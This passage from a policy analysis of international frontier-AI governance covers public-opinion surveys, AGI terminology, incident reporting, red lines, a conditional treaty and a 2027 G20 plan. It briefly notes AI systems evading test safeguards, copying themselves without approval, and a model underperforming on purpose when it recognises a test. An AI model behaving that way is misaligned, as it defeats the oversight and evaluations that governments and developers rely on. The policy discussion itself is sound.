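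People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first (roughly 56% to 44%). They favoured government authority and international rules by only about three points each. People in five of the countries preferred international rules, but Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. Public support for international rules is therefore weakest in the two countries whose consent matters most. Support for international rules was strongest for military AI, which governments have excluded from the work of the UN's scientific panel and Dialogue.

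People who thought AI was riskier had a stronger preference for safety. This fits the idea that warnings increase support for safeguards, but Lundgren and Tallberg only measured people's views of the risk and did not try to change them. They also compared the public with well-educated, well-paid managers and professionals, probably the group in their sample most like diplomats. This elite cared less than the public about putting safety first and was no keener on international rules.

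Fear of AI may also increase support for things a sponsor doesn't want. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, in which those who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of military AI. The researchers had expected the opposite. This is a correlation, and people who think AI is powerful may both fear it and want their own army to have it. If so, a campaign that describes AI as a security threat could help pay for weapons.

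How persuasive a description is also depends on its audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024. The groups and dates differ too much for a precise comparison, but the graduates who staff foreign ministries may not be persuaded by a statement that persuades voters.

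### Should a resolution name AGI?

Glenn thinks international discussions of AI are confusing because people use one term for three things: narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. Narrow AI is a tool with a limited purpose, and he includes today's chatbots in this category. AGI could act independently and rewrite its own code, while superintelligence would set its own goals beyond human control. He compares the three to a young child, a teenager and an adult, because parents have the most influence before a child grows up. He thinks each kind needs different rules, and that rules for AGI have to cover what the system does by itself as well as what people do with it. He wants the General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI.

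Broader terms have made it easier to get signatures. Stubb and Støre called their appeal *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. According to President Stubb's office, 22 leaders from 20 countries had signed at its launch, and more joined later. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that the organisers also chose not to ask for a slowdown or pause. Stubb personally wanted a UN institution like the nuclear energy agency, but left its form open to avoid losing governments wary of the UN. The United States, China, the United Kingdom and France still weren't among the first signatories, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

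A sponsor could write the operative sentence of a General Assembly resolution in either way:

- *Naming AGI:* "Decides to hold a special session in 2027 on preventing loss of human control over artificial general intelligence and superintelligence."
- *In broader terms:* "Decides to hold a special session in 2027 on safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence."

The first sentence would oblige the Assembly to discuss whether people could lose control of such systems and how to prevent it, so delegates could not spend the session on school connectivity. They could still spend it arguing about what AGI is, or say that there is nothing to regulate because AGI doesn't exist yet. The Chinese translation might also seem to be about models that people already use, because, as Transformer notes, the Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

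More governments would support the second sentence, but it would oblige them to discuss only some aspect of AI safety. They could spend the whole session on unreliable chatbots and children's privacy without mentioning loss of control.

Describing the risk in terms of model behaviours would avoid most of these difficulties. The session could be on "frontier AI models that can evade human oversight, replicate themselves without human approval or otherwise escape human control". Delegates would have to discuss loss of control but would not need to agree whether any model was AGI. A sponsor could cite the Seoul ministers' statement of 2024 as a precedent, since it used similar wording on evasion and replication. China did not join that statement, but its leaders now talk about human control.

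Glenn could object that this leaves out how much more dangerous a superintelligence would be than a model that copies itself today. A preamble could mention AGI and superintelligence without making the session depend on their definitions.

### The costs of alarm

A sponsor who overstates a danger may lose credibility. Reif wrote in April 2026 that the debate over whether transformative AI had arrived was "settled", because Anthropic had judged a new model too dangerous for public release. By Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, that was premature. A minister who repeated the claim and saw a mostly normal economy a year later might take the next warning less seriously. Carnegie Endowment (2023) had cautioned that claims about imminent superintelligence were speculative and could lead governments into risky policies. Stubb and Støre risked less credibility by starting from the fact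 that capable AI systems had already gotten around the safeguards on their tests.

Secrecy is a danger if alarm persuades governments to put defence ministries in charge. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended acquiring AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb in secret. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to increase secrecy and make public debate about the risks harder. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) adds that by treating AI leadership as a matter of national security, policymakers create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". Governments might also classify incident reports that other countries need. If they declared frontier models a military matter, those models would fall outside the mandates of the UN panel and the Dialogue.

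People may also give up if they think disaster is certain or that nobody can stop the race. None of the surveys above measured fatalism, so it is hard to say how common it is, but some campaigners worry about it. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, accused AI companies of having "already lost control of their products", but said that the leaders' speeches at the UN should dispel the idea that an AI disaster is inevitable. Glenn recalls that many people during the Cold War thought a nuclear world war was inevitable, but that shared fear of the arms race still led to agreements to manage it. Fear was useful then because governments had something specific to agree on, such as a limit on missiles.

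## What could governments commit to, and in which forum?

Proposals for governments that want to act on loss of control range from an agreed definition of an AI incident to an agency whose inspectors could enter a data centre. The table lists eight, roughly from least to most demanding. A permanent UN agenda item would demand less of any one government than a duty to report incidents. But a few governments can agree on reporting among themselves, whereas an agenda item has to go through the whole General Assembly.

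| Proposal | What governments would have to do | Who would have to agree | How others could check | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common definition and reporting of AI incidents | Make developers report serious incidents, and warn other countries | Any group can start, but most of the value depends on the US and China | Compare developers' reports with victims' reports | Reports show rivals where a country is weak |
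| Shared evaluation methods | Test frontier models in the same way | Countries with testing institutes | A second institute repeats the tests | Tests cannot yet show that a model is safe |
| Permanent UN agenda item on frontier AI | Debate the subject every year | A majority of the General Assembly | The agenda is public | The debate may lead nowhere |
| Guterres's framework for managing risk | Probably assess risks and share lessons in a comparable form | Nearly all UN members, in practice | National reports and independent oversight | Too vague to restrain anyone |
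| Red lines | Prohibit certain uses and behaviours | Above all the US and China | Tests, audits and whistleblowers | Nobody may notice when a model crosses one |
| Treaty text prepared for a crisis | Nothing until they activate it | A few drafters now, the US and China later | Exercises beforehand, monitoring afterwards | It may not fit the crisis that comes |
| Treaty with thresholds | Audit models above a threshold and pause dangerous ones | The US and China | Chip sales, satellite images and inspections | A dangerous model may stay below the threshold |
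| Agency with inspectors | Admit foreign inspectors | The US and China | The inspectors report what they find | Governments want to protect their secrets |

### Incidents and evaluations

Incident reporting is a natural place to start because it could build support for stronger measures. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals researchers had published since 2023, warns that people may respond only to concrete harm. It therefore recommends that governments require companies to report incidents, and let citizens report them too, without waiting for a treaty.

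If governments committed to exchanging reports of AI incidents, a lot would depend on how they defined an incident. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) shows documented AI incidents rising from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024, based on OECD data. Most concerned subjects such as digital security, privacy and accountability. Exchanging reports on all of them would mean more than 21 a day at the 2024 rate, and governments could easily overlook a report that a model had copied itself.

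A narrower definition could cover any case in which a frontier model, in testing or in use, enters an outside system without permission, copies itself beyond its developer's control or keeps running after being told to stop. It should include cases that cause no harm, because they can warn governments before anyone is hurt.

Officials could compare developers' reports with those of victims. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make providers of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). If a hospital reported a break-in by an AI agent and no developer did, officials would know a developer's report was missing. Companies may object that reports help criminals and competitors, but a first notice could leave out technical details.

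Shared evaluation methods would help governments trust each other's results. The British and American institutes have already jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which Scholefield and colleagues take as proof that public bodies can do this. But the science is immature, and small changes to the wording of a question can significantly change a model's score. The British institute has said its evaluations can't certify a model as safe.

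According to Scholefield and colleagues, the researcher Luca Righetti argues that a model that can't answer hard biology questions probably can't help anyone build a biological weapon, but one that can answer them isn't necessarily dangerous. He suggests working backwards from evidence that would persuade policymakers to pause development, such as a randomised trial of whether an AI model helps non-experts make a weapon. Low scores have since become less reassuring, because a model that recognises a test may do badly on purpose.

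### A UN agenda item and the AGI report

The General Assembly can keep a subject on its agenda by asking in each resolution for the item to return at a later session. It has kept climate change on its agenda this way since Malta's request in 1988. An item on frontier AI would give governments a regular opportunity to negotiate a resolution, which the Global Dialogue does not provide. Governments could also use that opportunity for general speeches, so the sponsor would need to bring a draft resolution that calls for a decision.

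The best-known request for an Assembly debate comes from a 2025 report for the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, a group of former Assembly presidents who have good contacts but no votes. Jerome Glenn chaired the expert panel that wrote it. In the Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he called for a session on AGI to discuss four things:

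- an observatory to track progress towards AGI and give early warnings
- an international system of best practices and certification for secure and trustworthy AGI
- a UN framework convention on AGI, with shared objectives and flexible protocols
- a study of whether a UN agency for AGI would be feasible

The Assembly has not held such a session. Of the four requests, the framework convention would probably achieve the most. Governments could agree on general duties first and add limits in later protocols, as they did for the ozone layer. The observatory would partly duplicate the scientific panel, although it could issue warnings between annual reports. A feasibility study would be easy to accept because it would commit governments to almost nothing. Certification looks premature while the institutes that test models say they can't provide it.

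Glenn says that without regulation it is "inevitable" that humanity will lose control of AI. This claim is much stronger than the UN panel's finding that science cannot guarantee safety. His requests don't depend on the claim, and a sponsor would do better to rely on the panel's finding.

### The framework Guterres wants

The Brussels Times reported that the framework Guterres requested at the Bridgetown summit would have "independent, credible oversight". The Emirati news agency WAM (2026) reported that he also spoke of comparable assessments, common terminology, lessons from serious incidents and help for countries to test AI in local conditions. He did not want to assume that one model suits every country. It therefore seems that the framework would coordinate national policies rather than set a common limit, and it is unclear what a government would have to do to comply.

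*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) had already proposed a more detailed roadmap, with six annexes that governments could negotiate. The first was a common framework for testing frontier models, with shared risk categories and thresholds for disclosure. The others covered false information, access to computing power, AI in public administration, compatible national rules and options for international institutions.

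Putting all six in one package would give poorer countries a reason to support the testing annex. But a quarrel about election content could then delay testing of dangerous models, unless governments could adopt the annexes separately. Camelli and de Mooij wanted to prepare the roadmap over the first two Dialogues. The first ended with only a summary, so nearly all the work remains.

### Red lines and the deadline governments missed

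The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Maria Ressa announced during the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2025, asked governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Its organisers gave examples of uses that the red lines could prohibit, such as putting AI in command of nuclear weapons or using it for mass surveillance, and of AI behaviours, such as a system copying itself without permission. They left the list itself to governments.

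Governments will almost certainly miss the deadline. On 4 December, with less than four weeks left, no forum had opened negotiations on a list. The closest results are the unwritten understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI and the two-year mandate to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons. The deadline was always ambitious, because it gave governments only 15 months to conclude an agreement.

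Governments could easily accept the ban on AI-designed biological weapons that Dario Amodei proposed to the Security Council, because the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits them. For the same reason, the ban would add little unless it also required developers to test whether their models can design such weapons and to withhold any that can.

Red lines on model behaviour are harder to enforce, because a developer may not know that its model has crossed one. A rule that no model may copy itself would penalise developers for bad luck and give them a reason not to test for copying. It would work better as a duty on developers to respond when copying occurs. For example, if a model copied itself in a test, its developer would have to stop training until an outside evaluator agreed that the cause had been found and fixed. An auditor could then check the company's records to see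 whether it had complied.

### A text for the day after a disaster

After a disaster, governments may want to stop frontier development within days but have no legal or practical way to do it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) use the term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional ability to halt dangerous AI work when governments decide to. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks advanced AI will probably cause human extinction if developers continue as they are. They want an eventual halt that might last for decades.

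A government can want the ability to halt AI development without sharing that forecast, just as a city can build a fire station without expecting to burn down. Barnett and Scher add that the same monitoring would help against terrorism.

Besides a draft treaty, governments would need to know where the large data centres are, who can order each one to stop, and what evidence would allow work to resume. They could rehearse these steps before any of them ratified the treaty.

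The main political difficulty is agreeing on who could trigger a halt. Neither Washington nor Beijing would join if a simple majority of members could impose one, but if each could block it, the halt might never start. Each would also worry that the other would call for a halt while holding the lead. A halt that lapsed after 90 days unless both renewed it would reduce that fear, but development might restart too soon. Barnett and Scher list difficulty of implementation and slower benefits from AI among their plan's disadvantages, and say that it is not a complete strategy.

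### The conditional AI safety treaty

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that lets development continue unless evaluators find an unacceptable risk. Two of the three belong to the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on the subject. Their treaty would work in four steps:

1. The members' AI safety institutes choose a threshold for the amount of computation that goes into training a model. Models below it face no requirements under the treaty.
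2. Public evaluators test each model above the threshold at intervals during its development, with some access to its internal workings. Accredited private firms can audit the developer's security and risk management.
3. The institutes have to be convinced that the model poses no unacceptable risk, whether from loss of control, other malfunctions or misuse.
4. If they find an unacceptable risk, the member governments ensure that development pauses.

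The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models. Some rival proposals would let a single international laboratory build models that are too dangerous for anyone else to build, but Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt such a laboratory.

The treaty's first trigger is the amount of computation used in training, although people sometimes describe treaties like this one as having a capability threshold. Regulators can estimate that amount before training begins from the number of chips and how long they will run, but they can learn what a model can do only by testing it. The treaty therefore uses computation to choose which models to test, and the test results to decide whether to pause.

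The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set the threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold range. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, some 300 times the lowest proposed threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose a systemic risk.

Any fixed threshold also goes out of date. Suppose that better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a developer could match a model that once needed 10²⁵ operations with 1.25 × 10²⁴, an eighth as many, and stay well below the threshold. Some researchers therefore want regulators to revise the threshold every couple of months, which no treaty conference could do. Letting technical institutes revise it would help. Developers could also move computation from the main training run to later stages,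 and experts disagree about whether those stages should count.

The hardest choice is whether evaluators must prove that a model is dangerous or its developer must prove that it is safe. An ambiguous result would stop training only if the burden were on the developer. Other risky industries often put the burden on the operator. The American nuclear regulator, for instance, has a goal that a reactor's core should suffer damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for loss of control of AI, so a strict burden on developers might stop frontier development. Some supporters would welcome that, but the United States and China would probably refuse to sign such an agreement.

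Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial records the most feasible way for governments to check compliance, followed by satellite and energy monitoring, then inspections, and then devices built into chips, which need more research. Cloud companies could also report customers who use unusual amounts of computing power. These methods are better at detecting large training runs than at showing what a model has learned.

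Enforcement would still rest with each government. If foreign institutes judged an American model too dangerous and the US government disagreed, it could let the training continue. The American institute also receives about $10 million a year, an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The United States would probably have to spend more before it could properly audit its own companies, let alone foreign ones.

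### An agency with inspectors

Findings from international inspectors could be more believable than reports from a rival government. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of cheating can request a "challenge inspection". Members have been very reluctant to use this power, although the possibility of an inspection may deter some cheating. An AI agency would also face the risk that an inspector who understood a frontier model well enough to judge it would learn how to build one.

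Robert Trager and colleagues suggested a less intrusive version, in which an agency would certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether each government enforces the agreed standards on its own developers. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, so staying out would be expensive. This would need fewer inspectors inside laboratories and give even a small country a reason to join if the United States and China did. But a bloc without those two might hurt itself more than it hurt the countries it excluded, because it would give up the best models.

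### Four routes to an agreement

These proposals could reach governments by different routes, and the choice affects which of them are realistic.

| Route | Legitimacy | Speed | Are the United States and China included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal UN process | High, because every member has a vote | Slow | Yes, but neither has to accept a result |
| Small group that later expands | Moderate | Perhaps a year | Yes, if the group is the G20 |
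| Coalition of middle powers | Moderate among members, weak outside | Fairly quick | No |
| US–China agreement opened to others | Low at first | Quick if both leaders want it | Yes |

Camelli and de Mooij concede that the OECD, the G7 and regional bodies can move faster on technical standards, but they think only the UN can bring together all the governments that regulate AI, the companies that build it and the people it affects. More than 150 countries have no computing hubs for AI and would have no say if the countries with hubs wrote the rules. A universal process suits an agenda item or a framework convention, but it is poorly suited to emergency rules because too many governments would have to agree to each revision.

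About half of the UN's members have some representation in the G20, because the EU and the African Union belong to it. The G20 also includes both the United States and China, the main homes of frontier developers, while the G7 does not include China. Its weakness is that it usually needs all its members to agree.

Middle powers could agree on definitions and tests without waiting for the United States or China. Their main means of influence is restricting access to their markets, as Macron suggested doing to companies that refuse the principles of the Paris Call. Losing access to a market as large as the EU could be expensive for those companies. But a coalition with no frontier developers could not pause a training run in California, and its members also depend on American models.

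An agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly all frontier AI development. If they opened it to other countries, those countries would have to accept terms they had not written. They might do so for a warning system that protects them, but they would resist an arrangement that reserved the most powerful models for the two founders.

The G20 looks like the best place to start, because it could include the developers' home states without leaving every decision to them. The UN could then open the agreed text to all its members. If the United States refused, the other G20 members could still adopt the text as a coalition, although it would have much less effect.

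### Britain's plan for the G20

Andy Burnham, British prime minister since July, has offered to sponsor such an agreement. He told the General Assembly in September that the G20 would work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026). ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports that he called Britain an honest broker and recalled that the G20 had set up small working groups after the 2008 financial crisis to write principles for each country to implement.

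On 30 November he named the plan the Manchester Compact and set out four "guardrails". As summarised by the Prime Minister's Office, AI should do what people want, and people should be able to see when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. The public should be confident that AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

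The second and third could become duties that others can check. The first is closest to the problem of losing control, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee it. Burnham was relying on a letter in which Britain's AI Security Institute said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute also said it was highly uncertain about the future. It plans to publish proposed international standards before the Miami summit, and Burnham has offered the institute's help to other countries.

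Britain will seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government may reasonably fear that acting alone would drive companies away, but it could require one leading developer, London-based Google DeepMind, to report incidents now and show the other members that the rule works.

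An unnamed senior figure described the approach as almost a coalition of the willing, according to a Politico report summarised by the Greek news site Enikos. Few people know what form the compact will take, and Burnham will probably avoid a big initiative in Miami and begin private talks instead. The Foreign Office told MPs on 27 November that it would publish its full G20 priorities after the Miami summit, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

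### One agreement through the 2027 calendar

A duty to report incidents would be the easiest of the stronger commitments to get through the G20. It needs no new institution of the kind Washington opposes, and the United States and China have already announced a channel for such reports. The text could fit in two sentences: "Each government will require frontier developers on its territory to report serious incidents within 72 hours. It will promptly warn every country that the incident affects." A short annex would define "serious incidents".

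The table shows how that text could move through the year. The roles are suggestions, and the governments named have announced none of them except the British and Swiss plans to host summits.

| When | Sponsor | Text | Decision needed | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | The new Secretary-General | A letter backing a common definition | The Security Council recommends a candidate and the Assembly appoints one | Nobody is in office |
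| January to April | The United Kingdom | The two sentences and the annex | A G20 working group accepts a draft | Washington rejects a duty, or Beijing prefers to work through the UN |
| May, days unconfirmed | Barbados | A line on incidents in the Dialogue's "common understandings" | Governments agree to include it | The line becomes a general reference to safety |
| 21–22 June | Switzerland | A pledge by companies to use the definition | Frontier developers sign | Companies leave out incidents during testing |
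| From September | Barbados and Norway | A General Assembly resolution opening the system to all | A majority supports it | Governments wait for the review of the Compact |
| 27–28 November | The United Kingdom | The Manchester Compact, including the duty | G20 leaders adopt it | One government insists on a voluntary version |

The first step is in doubt because the Security Council held its tenth straw poll on 30 November without finding a successor to Guterres. Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears* reports that some diplomats expect a caretaker if the deadlock lasts. A caretaker could continue existing work but would have little authority to press governments for a framework Guterres had requested. The British draft should therefore not depend on the secretary-general.

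In May the Dialogue moves to New York to meet alongside a UN forum on science and technology for development, as the UN General Assembly (2025) decided. Many delegates will probably come with development in mind. Barbados could present incident reporting as a way for small countries to hear about an attack in time to respond. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* notes that the search for common understandings was the most significant change in the last draft of the resolution, so at least some governments wanted the second Dialogue to produce more than a summary.

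The Global Digital Compact review is separate from the Dialogue, which can feed into it but can't replace it. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* gives the review's expected timing as the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, but no exact date is confirmed. A sponsor who also wants a separate agenda item on frontier AI should propose it by about mid-July, in time for the provisional agenda.

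The next AI summit falls between the two, in Geneva on 21 and 22 June, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* reports that its motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Companies will attend, so it is a better place than the UN to obtain their promises. Switzerland wants the summit to help establish stable processes for international dialogue, and a list of companies that have adopted the definition could be a modest start.

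The leaders meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait that long to act. At the UN panel's doubling times, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would grow roughly three- to eightfold by then. G20 members could shorten the wait by using the definition provisionally as soon as the working group agrees on it, perhaps in April.

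The sponsor should also avoid making each step depend on the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five steps had an 80% chance of success. The plan would have a 33% chance if all five had to succeed, but a 64% chance if only the working group's draft and the leaders' decision were essential. This difference is a reason to treat support from the Dialogue, the companies and the new Secretary-General as useful rather than necessary.

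The plan is most likely to fail because of the United States. Trump has dismissed international guardrails, and Burnham needs him to consent or at least not object. If the United States accepted the definition but refused the duty to report, Britain could put that duty in a protocol that willing governments sign in Manchester and others can join later. American companies with offices in those countries might then have to report some incidents, but a test in California that went wrong without affecting any signatory could still be kept secret.
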